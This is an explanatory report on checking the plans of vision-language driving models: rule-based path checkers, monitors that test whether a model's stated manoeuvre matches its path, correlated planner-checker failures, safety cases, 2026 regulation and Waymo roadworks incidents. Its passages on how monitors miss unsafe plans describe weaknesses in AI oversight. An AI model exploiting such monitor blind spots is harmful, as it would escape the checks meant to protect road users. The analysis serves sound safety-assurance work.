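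Other checkers apply more rules. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) compares each of a planner's 32 candidate paths with a sheet of facts about the scene. A path fails if a corner of the car leaves the free width of the road, if it comes too close to a listed road user, if it uses the oncoming lane improperly, or if it crosses the stop line at a red light. It also fails if the front bumper goes more than three metres beyond the free stretch of road. The planner then chooses from the remaining paths. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) checks the control command and replaces any command that breaks a rule with the nearest one that satisfies all the rules.

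These checks depend on an accurate description of the scene. The guard in *Herding* takes its description from the driving system it is guarding, so it cannot account for a pedestrian whom that system misses.

The rules also cover only the situations they were written for. A path that goes against an officer's signals from the kerb can still avoid every obstacle, stay on the road and obey the green light, just as a path past the burning car can.

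### What happens after a rejection

A checker can adjust a bad path instead of discarding it. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a system called SafetyNet that adjusts a path if the car could not physically follow it, if it breaks a traffic rule, or if a collision is likely. The paper notes that researchers have also tried VLMs as the safety layer, but SafetyNet does not use them because they can be slow and can hallucinate. The many false alarms VLMs raised when judging paths drawn on camera images support that choice.

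The system needs a fallback when no acceptable path exists. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives robots four fallbacks in a fixed order: stop, reverse to the last position with an acceptable action, plan again with more candidates, and call a remote operator. A car on a motorway would need a different order, because stopping in a live lane is dangerous and reversing is worse. The paper also calls for developers to report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops can avoid collisions without being useful.

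### Checking the path against the stated manoeuvre

If a VLA writes out its reasoning, a monitor can also check whether its path matches the text, for example by testing whether the path moves left when the text includes "nudge left". In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tried this on 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in NVIDIA's simulator on scenes reconstructed from real drives.

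They first judged each text by hand, without using the path. They accepted a text if its claims about the scene were right, the manoeuvre was safe and the stated reason justified the manoeuvre. Of the 150 texts, 100 passed, and 43 of the 50 failures included a false or unsupported claim about the scene. Texts about following another vehicle passed more often (40 of 52) than those about changing lanes (16 of 42).

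For the 100 acceptable texts, the researchers labelled whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. In 26 cases it did not. They then tested how well automatic monitors could find those 26.

The simplest monitor converts the text and the path into standard labels, such as "turn left", and compares them. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Another monitor gives the text and the path's coordinates to a judge model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5 and raises an alarm if the score is 1 or 2.

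Coordinates alone can mislead the judge because "left" in the text usually means left within the lane. The most accurate monitor therefore adds a detailed map. It lists the routes the car could follow from its current lane and picks the one closest to the planned path, the route $j$ that minimises

$$\sum_k e_{k,j}^2 ,$$

where $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance from the centre of route $j$ at point $k$. "Nudge left" then becomes a question about whether the car moves left relative to that centre line. In one example, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left, as its text said it would. Manalu and colleagues' comparison of path endpoints with stated directions lacked this correction.

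Picking the route that best fits the path could hide a wrong turn, because a car that turns right by mistake would still be well centred in the right-turn lane. The judge also receives the total change in heading, which should reveal most of these errors.

| Judge | Caught, coordinates only (of 26) | False alarms, coordinates only (of 74) | Caught, with lane data (of 26) | False alarms, with lane data (of 74) | Median delay, with lane data |
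|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every judge, mostly by reducing false alarms. But there were only 26 mismatches, so the true detection rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be from about 62% to 91%.

Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash checks one plan, and 424 metres while Qwen3.5-4B does. Jev 1.14 returns a probability for each score and writes no text. It is nearly fast enough to check every plan, but it raised a false alarm on 30% of the matching pairs. If that rate held in ordinary driving, Jev would raise about three false alarms a second.

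Requiring two alarms in a row cut Qwen3.5-4B's false alarms from 16 to 2 on 92 pairs with enough earlier plans, but it also cut the number of mismatches caught from 22 to 15 out of 25. That trade-off might suit an alarm that triggers hard braking, where a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

### Why agreement is not enough

The text and path can both be wrong even when they agree, because the same model produces them from the same images. If a VLA misreads the officer's raised palm as a wave, it can output "proceed as directed" and plan a path through the junction, and even a perfect consistency monitor will raise no alarm. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the text proposes nudging left to overtake although a car is approaching in the opposite lane, and a path that did this would match the text.

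Two of the nine unsafe paths that came with acceptable text matched the text, as did five of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. A mismatch doesn't prove that a path is unsafe either, since 19 of the 26 mismatched paths were safe. If the text is wrong, making the car follow it could replace a safe path with a dangerous one.

Mismatches are still a useful warning. About 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. With Claude Opus 5.5 and lane data, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple rule flagged four unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. It raised an alarm if another road user was in the area the car could reach within two seconds. Yu and colleagues caution that a more capable path checker might outperform this rule, partly because the simulator did not provide traffic-light states or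 physical boundaries.

These results also assume that a person has removed the unreliable texts, which nobody can do in a moving car. Only 72 of the original 150 pairs had acceptable text, a matching path and a safe plan. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the share in everyday driving could be quite different. They ran the monitors on recorded plans, so the study doesn't show whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

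### Slow advice for a fast planner

The delays matter less if the VLM only provides guidance to a fast planner that controls the car without waiting for the VLM. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* describes several versions of this slow-and-fast design. In Senna, the VLM outputs a decision in words and a separate planner turns it into a path. In FasionAD, a learned switch determines when to use the VLM's guidance.

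The advice can also change the planner's settings. In *VLM-UDMC* (2025), a controller updates the car's movement 20 times a second, while a slower VLM changes what the controller should avoid. For example, if the VLM detects a pedestrian near the car, it can mark the lane on the right as closed. The self-driving truck company PlusAI (2025) describes a similar division between a fast model called Reflex and a VLM called Reasoning, which suggests slowing down or shifting lanes in unfamiliar scenes.

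Any advice from the model is out of date by the time it arrives, so *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) labels each request with the time of its camera frame and offers three ways to use a late reply. The system can follow the model's earlier choice directly, switch to the current path most like it, or treat it as a preference when choosing among current paths. If no valid reply arrives, the planner continues alone and stops cautiously when necessary.

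Measured response times vary widely. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) presents DualDriveVLA, which runs a fast planner first and calls a VLM only if the planner's output scores poorly. *ASSCG* (2026) uses a learned gate to choose between a fast and a slow version of ReCogDrive. *LISN* (2025) measures VLM delays in a mobile robot. The table converts the times into distance travelled at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second).

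| System | Response time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| DualDriveVLA's VLM baseline | 280 ms | 3.9 m |
| DualDriveVLA, average | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| ReCogDrive | 350 ms | 4.9 m |
| ReCogDrive with ASSCG, average | 270 ms | 3.8 m |
| LISN, slow loop (robot) | 7.09 s | 99 m |
| LISN, fast loop (robot) | 5 ms | 7 cm |

The driving times were measured on a data-centre graphics processor, not a vehicle computer. The averages also don't show how long the slowest cases take. DualDriveVLA calls its VLM in the roughly 15% of scenes it identifies as difficult. If that call adds the usual 280 milliseconds, the fast planner must take about 108, and the scenes that need both take about 388. The car then travels 5.4 metres before it has a path, further than if it had used the VLM alone.

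The system can also fail to call the VLM when needed, for example because the fast planner doesn't recognise a fire. DualDriveVLA averages 91.0 on NAVSIM and ASSCG averages 91.4, compared with 90.8 for their baselines, but these averages provide little evidence about such cases.

### Developers' safety layers

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, says its vision-language model gives structured guidance to the planner but never outputs a path. Safety-critical control stays with the fast system, under what the company calls formal safety layers. This limits the effect of a bad answer, although the guidance can still influence which path the planner chooses.

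Waymo describes its validation layer as an independent "hard backstop" for every path, but it wrote earlier that the decoder that generates the car's paths also generates signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a decoder error could affect both a path and its validation. Waymo's posts don't cover how the layer uses the signals or how many bad paths it catches.

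NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software has a conventional safety stack alongside its end-to-end stack. According to Constellation Research, Jensen Huang also listed a policy and safety evaluator. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the safety checks on Alpamayo as independent.

Outside bodies have assessed parts of NVIDIA's system. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that TÜV SÜD certified the company's cybersecurity process and that TÜV Rheinland completed a safety assessment of DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. Euro NCAP named the Mercedes-Benz CLA the best performer of 2025 in its European new-car tests, which cover crash protection and features such as automatic braking and lane keeping.

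These assessments are evidence of sound engineering and good emergency braking. As Kani describes them, they do not measure how often the conventional stack catches a dangerous plan from a VLA. The Euro NCAP award also came from tests in 2025, before NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's own inspection lab checks whether partners have integrated the company's safety components properly, so its inspections are not an outside test of those components.

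### When the planner and checker fail together

The usual argument for a checker multiplies two failure rates. If a planner and a checker each fail once in 10,000 situations, and their failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million. In Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, the correlation between failures changes this result. If both systems have failure rate $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

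$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Both fail, if each fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 100 million |
| 0.0001 | once in 50 million |
| 0.01 | once in about 1 million |
| 0.1 | once in about 100,000 |
| 0.6 | once in about 17,000 |

If failures of the model and the checker have a correlation of just 0.01, both fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, the checker prevents only 40% of the model's failures.

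Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. Giving the networks separate training data reduced the correlation on letters from about 0.71 to 0.58, while changing their design made almost no difference. These tasks were simple, and a camera and a radar should have less in common than two image classifiers. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that two networks are independent just because a company trained them separately.

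The *Mosaic* experiment shows a similar pattern. Its combined system had 16 collisions. If the two planners failed independently and the verifier always recognised the safe path, the expected number would be $1118 \times (25/1118)^2$, or about 0.6. A real combination can therefore collide far more often than the multiplied failure rates predict. The gap doesn't directly measure how correlated the planners' failures are, because some of the 16 may be cases where the verifier missed a safe path.

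Using different kinds of sensors improves reliability, but the sensors can still fail together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes three independently engineered systems that vote, and calculates a failure rate of at most $3cp^2$, where $p$ is the failure rate of each system and $c$ limits how much more often two systems fail together than independence would predict. The paper acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults unrelated to weather. Frozen or delayed frames can corrupt sensor data before the system combines it, and a calibration error can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor appears healthy.

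Situations where a planner fails are also likely to be hard for its checker. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) allows for this by giving the driving policy a higher failure rate when perception has failed. Some of its simulations assume that the policy fails once in a million times after a correct and timely detection, but once in a thousand after a perception failure. A checker that relies on the same failed perception could fail much more often, because it would approve nearly every path towards the missed object.

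Developers therefore need to know the checker's miss rate $m$ on the planner's own dangerous paths. Such paths reach the brakes and steering at a rate of $p\,m$, whatever causes the correlation. In Yu and colleagues' study, the best monitors missed two of nine unsafe paths, so $m$ could be from about 6% to 55%. Reducing one dangerous plan in 10,000 to one in 100 million would require an $m$ of one in 10,000. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, a developer would have to run the checker on about 30,000 of the planner's dangerous paths without a miss.

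## What a safety case would have to show

A checker's miss rate is evidence about one part of a car. To argue that the whole car is safe enough for a particular use, a developer writes a safety case, which states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. New United Nations rules for automated driving will require a safety case.

Motorway roadworks are a useful example because driverless cars have recently handled them badly. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. News reports of the incident don't mention Waymo's VLM, so the example here is an imaginary driverless car in which a VLM looks for lane closures and advises a faster planner.

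### A claim about roadworks

The developer could claim that the car will enter a closed lane at no more than one in 100,000 roadworks closures, rather than that it is "safe at roadworks", which is too vague to test. That number is only an illustration, and a regulator might want a stricter one.

The claim also needs an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the developer intends the system for. For this car, it could be motorways in one country at up to 100 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain, with standard cones and signs. The domain could exclude places where a worker directs traffic by hand, but then the car has to detect that worker and switch to a fallback. If the car relies on the VLM for this and the VLM misses the worker, it will keep giving advice outside its domain. The safety case also has to name the model version, prompt, cameras and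 computer, since changing any of them can change the advice.

The developer then lists the hazards and rates each by its severity, its likelihood, and how well somebody could still control the car. In a driverless car, nobody on board can take over.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed closure | The VLM reports an open lane because lanes are usually open | The car hits workers or equipment |
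| False closure | The VLM mistakes cones stored on the verge for a closure | The car brakes needlessly and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Wrong lane | The VLM confuses left and right | The car moves into the closed lane |
| Late advice | The VLM responds after the lane has begun to narrow | The car brakes hard or hits the cones |
| Correct advice without effect | The planner gives another hazard priority | The car enters the closed lane anyway |

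The later the VLM's advice arrives, the farther ahead the cameras must see. Suppose the car travels at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and needs one second to get the advice and five to change lanes. The VLM must then recognise the lane closure from at least 167 metres away. At that distance, a one-metre cone is just over two pixels high in a 448-pixel frame that spans 60 degrees. The developer would need sharper images, or evidence that the VLM can read the warning signs placed before the cones.

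Accurate evidence can still fail to support a claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters" to a safety case. These are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Suppose the VLM correctly reports a closure in 990 of 1,000 pictures of roadworks. One defeater is that every picture may contain a closure, in which case a program that always outputs "lane closed" would score 1,000. Others are that the pictures may come from the same sites as the training data, or that the planner may not use the VLM's output. The developer has to answer each defeater with further evidence or narrow the claim.

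In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that can follow spoken-style instructions such as "overtake". They identified five functions of the system and nine driving situations, including changing lanes and reversing, and examined what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They then wrote two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. A diagram links the top claim, that SimLingo is safe enough to use, to smaller claims and their evidence.

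The work is a useful template, but its claim applies only to the CARLA simulator, and roadworks are not among the nine situations. The argument concentrates on what passengers tell the car to do. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues leave conflicting sensor inputs and the handling of uncertainty for later work, and these are the main concerns for a roadworks adviser.

### How a VLM strains the standards

ISO 26262 is the main automotive standard for harm caused by malfunctions. As *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works correctly but not well enough, and UL 4600 provides a framework for the overall safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on managing AI risks throughout the AI system's life.

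If a camera cable fails and the VLM receives a black frame, ISO 26262 covers the fault, and engineers can design the car to detect it and slow down. If the camera and computer work correctly but the VLM reports a closed lane as open, the error falls under ISO 21448. To classify an error this way, engineers need to know what the system should have done. With ordinary software, they can check its behaviour against a written requirement. The supplier of a general-purpose model probably never wrote one for roadworks, so the carmaker has to write it for a finished model and then test the model against it.

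Applying ISO 21448 involves looking for conditions that lead to poor results, such as low sun behind a row of cones. Knowing the training data helps, because conditions that are rare in it are a sensible place to look. If the supplier doesn't disclose the data, engineers have to find these conditions by testing alone. They also can't tell whether the training data included their test images.

Undisclosed data is an even bigger problem under ISO/PAS 8800, because an AI system's life cycle begins with its training data. A carmaker that fine-tunes a licensed model can document its own pictures of roadworks but not the much larger dataset that the supplier trained it on first. Waymo may be in a better position because it shares a parent company with Google, which develops Gemini.

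UL 4600 is the easiest fit because it doesn't prescribe particular tests. A carmaker could treat the VLM as a black box and argue from its results. The assessor would have to judge whether those results make up for the missing information about training. Until good evidence shows that they do, the undisclosed data should remain in the safety case as an unresolved defeater.

### Rules in late 2026

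In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for the first global rules on automated driving. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum approved identical requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, they form UN Regulation 185, and manufacturers can sell a vehicle approved in one participating country in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, they form Global Technical Regulation 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes Regulation 26 as a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into law.

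Regulation 185 was not yet in force in November 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both versions require manufacturers to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence includes a safety case, an audited safety management system, and tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. After launch, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles and report serious safety events. A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules depend more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A limit of one wrong entry in 100,000 closures would therefore have to come from the manufacturer. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs'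 *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also lets manufacturers choose how to apply the comparison with a competent driver, if they explain their choice.

The new rules cover level 3 and above, where the system does all the driving within its domain. They don't cover a level 2 system that gives the same roadworks advice to a supervised planner. Driver assistance has a separate rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), in force since September 2024. In a level 2 car, the driver is the fallback, so the safety case has to show that drivers keep watching the road. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and pay less attention.

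The UN rules are technology-neutral, and their published summaries describe no test specifically for language models. The closest thing to one is a Japanese proposal of October 2026 on end-to-end systems, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. In it, Japan raises the difficulty of explaining these systems' decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Japan suggests identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules. Approval authorities also lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, and WP.29 has since set up a working group on AI.

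The EU already has a type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, which requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk in relevant scenarios over its lifetime (text on EUR-Lex). The EU's AI Act, which covers AI in general, largely leaves the requirements for type-approved vehicles to vehicle law. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to the UN's, that of a careful and competent human driver. In 2025 the British government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

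The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft UN text in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In July it began updating its own voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and roadworks. Comments are due to stay open until July 2027. States can act sooner. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict where they operate.

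China has finished drafting a mandatory national standard, and *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported in June that it was going through approval. The standard sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation and adds standardised test scenarios. A Chinese delegate quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) said that the national rules would build on the UN text with more detailed provisions. If the test scenarios include roadworks, China could give manufacturers a more specific test than the UN does.

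### How much driving is enough

None of these rules removes the need to show that a failure is rare. If failures occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$, by the same formula as for events missing from a dataset. The highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

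This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ kilometres without a failure. The same formula applies if $n$ counts miles or roadworks instead.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car would have to travel $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$ miles, or about 275 million, without causing a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's 200 million miles would not be enough even with no deaths, since the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles.

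In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*. At that pace, the fleet would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles.

Evidence for the roadworks claim has to be counted in closures. Showing that a car wrongly enters no more than one closure in 100,000 would require 300,000 closures without a failure. If a car meets one closure in every 500 miles of motorway, that is 150 million motorway miles, and driving on city streets wouldn't count towards the total.

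Tests of cars that run the same software are probably not independent. On 5 November, the three Waymo cars drove into the same closure. Suppose a fleet passes 3,000 sites 100 times each. If all the cars behave alike at a given site, the developer has 3,000 independent tests rather than 300,000, and the upper bound is one in 1,000.

Splitting the claim into parts can make the evidence easier to collect. Suppose the planner alone would enter one closed lane in 1,000. The VLM must then prevent 99% of those errors to reduce the rate to one in 100,000. Its accuracy at ordinary closures is irrelevant because the planner already handles them. To show that the VLM meets this target, the developer needs 300 closures that the planner gets wrong, and the VLM must prevent the error at every one.

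In ordinary driving, a car would have to pass through about 300,000 closures to encounter 300 such closures, as many as it would take to test the whole claim directly. But engineers can recreate the difficult ones on a track or in simulation, and they can reuse recordings of them for the next version of the model. This works only if the recreated closures are as difficult as the real ones.

### After an update

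A clean record applies only to the software version that produced it. If the developer replaces or fine-tunes the VLM to help it recognise cones, the change could also affect how it reads signs. According to guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a software update should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. It is hard to establish which functions an update has left unchanged when a model uses the same parameters for all its tasks.

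The developer doesn't always have to begin again from zero. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two behave differently. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are their failure rates and $d$ is the share of closures at which they behave differently, then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+d .$$

If both versions behave identically on $m$ recorded closures, $d$ is below about $3/m$. Showing that $d$ is below one in 100,000 still takes 300,000 closures, but they can be recordings and nobody has to label them. A useful update will change some decisions. If it changes 200, people can review those 200 instead of all 300,000. The developer would still need closed-loop tests to see what the car does next.

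Waymo's experience with school buses shows why a fix needs its own evidence. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November 2025 to stop its cars from passing these buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted a 20th citation by 1 December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says that most of the violations came after Waymo had declared the update complete.

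Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but applying the 3/n rule requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met since then. A violation also leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it, so there could have been failures without citations.

### Crash records and investigations

Waymo's overall crash record looks good. By Waymo's own figures, reported in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Such comparisons depend on finding human drivers on similar roads, but differences in roads would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the crash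 rate per mile was falling, according to an analysis described in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Roadworks have nevertheless been a repeated problem. Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and in June the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. According to the recall filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards, might fail to recognise the construction zone, or both. A VLM that was better at recognising cones would help with the failure to recognise the zone, but might do nothing to correct the wrong priorities.

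Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in the summer. On 6 November, the day after the incursion, another of its cars tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in other states too. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV is in effect requesting a safety case for those situations.

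Other investigations show how hard it can be to tell which part of a system failed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that federal investigators found six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus. A simple count of violations would hide the fact that the software requested help and the human fallback gave the wrong answer.

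Investigators are also examining a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a child who crossed quickly from between stopped vehicles. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched in Austin.

### Whether a good fleet record is enough

Some people would argue that fleet outcomes are enough for a safety case. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the car hurts anyone, and a crash record includes every part of the system working together on real roads. If driverless cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers, keeping them off the road until someone can explain the VLM could lead to more injuries. Waymo made a version of this argument in 2025, when it answered questions about school buses by citing its overall injury record.

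This is a strong argument for letting a proven service continue, but much weaker evidence that the service is safe at roadworks. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them at roadworks. A fleet with 95% fewer would have five over the same distance. All five could happen at roadworks, which would make the fleet five times as dangerous there as human drivers despite the overall reduction.

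Crash records also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo says that the recent incursions on US Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they add nothing to its crash rate. But a car that drives into a work zone when nobody is in its path could do the same when workers are there. A CNN analysis from June, described in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, found hundreds of reported incidents of dangerous driving by robotaxis, including running red lights and ignoring road closures. Waymo called them largely isolated, and the analysis can't establish a rate without the number of rides.

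Regulators can use warning signs that appear sooner than injuries. A European Commission paper examined 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study and found that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. Measuring that distance would not detect a car entering an empty closed lane, so for roadworks the fleet should report every wrong entry and every closure it passes.

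None of this isolates the VLM's contribution. One test would be to remove the VLM from half of Waymo's fleet and compare crashes. If the VLM prevented 10% of injury crashes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require nearly 1,500 injury crashes in the half without it. If the VLM halved wrong entries at roadworks, about 47 wrong entries in that half would be enough. But removing the VLM from cars on public roads would be hard to justify if anyone expected it to help. A safer method is to run the planner twice in simulation from the same recorded moments, once with the VLM's advice and once without.

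A fleet record can therefore support a claim about the whole system in the places where it has driven. It can also reveal a recurrent problem and may show that a safety measure has failed. To support a claim about the VLM, the developer also needs records of what the VLM advised and whether that advice changed the path. California's order treats both kinds of evidence sensibly, since it restricts freeway driving but lets Waymo keep operating on other streets.

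### Tests and pass marks

Each failure found in earlier research suggests a test for the roadworks adviser. Most of the pass marks below are proposals and don't come from any standard. Several use 300 or 3,000 trials because a run with no failures then puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1% or 0.1%.

| Failure | Test | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice doesn't depend on the image | Edit 3,000 scenes to open or close a lane, keeping the prompt and ego status the same; add 300 black images | Correct change in 99% of the edited scenes; a report of no usable image for every black one | Proposal |
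| Poor visibility | Film real closures in the rain, glare and darkness that the domain allows | Fewer than 1% missed without a warning in each condition | Proposal |
| Wrong lane | Use 3,000 scenes, half of them mirrored, with signs edited to remain readable | No advice to enter the closed lane | Proposal |
| False confidence | Collect correct and incorrect advice from all the tests | A threshold that rejects 90% of errors and at most 5% of correct advice | Proposal |
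| Advice has no effect, or a harmful one | Run the planner with correct advice, no advice and deliberately wrong advice | Fewer wrong entries with correct advice than with none; no collision in 3,000 runs with wrong advice | Proposal |
| Gaps in the training data | Test 300 closures in regions absent from the developer's own data, counting each site once | No wrong entries | Proposal |
| Unreliable scoring | Have people check the automatic scorer on 300 dangerous answers | All 300 detected | Proposal |
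| Late advice | Measure delays on the vehicle's computer under full load | 99.9% of advice arrives in time for a normal lane change | Proposal |
| Checker shares the planner's errors | Test the checker on dangerous paths from this planner | A miss rate low enough to meet the overall claim | Proposal |
| Update introduces new errors | Compare both versions on recorded closures and repeat the other tests | People review every changed decision | Proposal; UN guidance calls for renewed certification after significant changes to certified functions |
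| Whole system is unsafe | Test in simulation, on a track and on the road | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | UN rules, with Regulation 185 not yet in force |

Some of these pass marks are far beyond published results. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, rejecting 90% of errors and only 5% of correct advice requires an AUROC of about 98 out of 100. The best small model on NuScenes-QA-mini reached 67. A developer could drop this criterion if the car didn't use the VLM's confidence, but would then need another way to detect bad advice on a clear image.

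The test with deliberately wrong advice also involves a compromise, because the planner must sometimes follow the VLM to benefit from it but will follow its mistakes if it always does. The planner should need less evidence for advice that makes it more cautious. It can accept a warning that a lane is closed on fairly weak evidence, as long as it slows down smoothly. It should never rely on VLM output that a lane is open when another sensor detects cones across it.

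Repeated attempts can make a pass meaningless. A VLM that misses 1% of closures has about a 5% chance of missing none in 300 trials. If a developer tests 20 such versions, each on a separate set of 300 closures, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. An outside assessor should therefore keep the test scenes secret, replace them regularly, and require the developer to report every failed attempt along with the pass.
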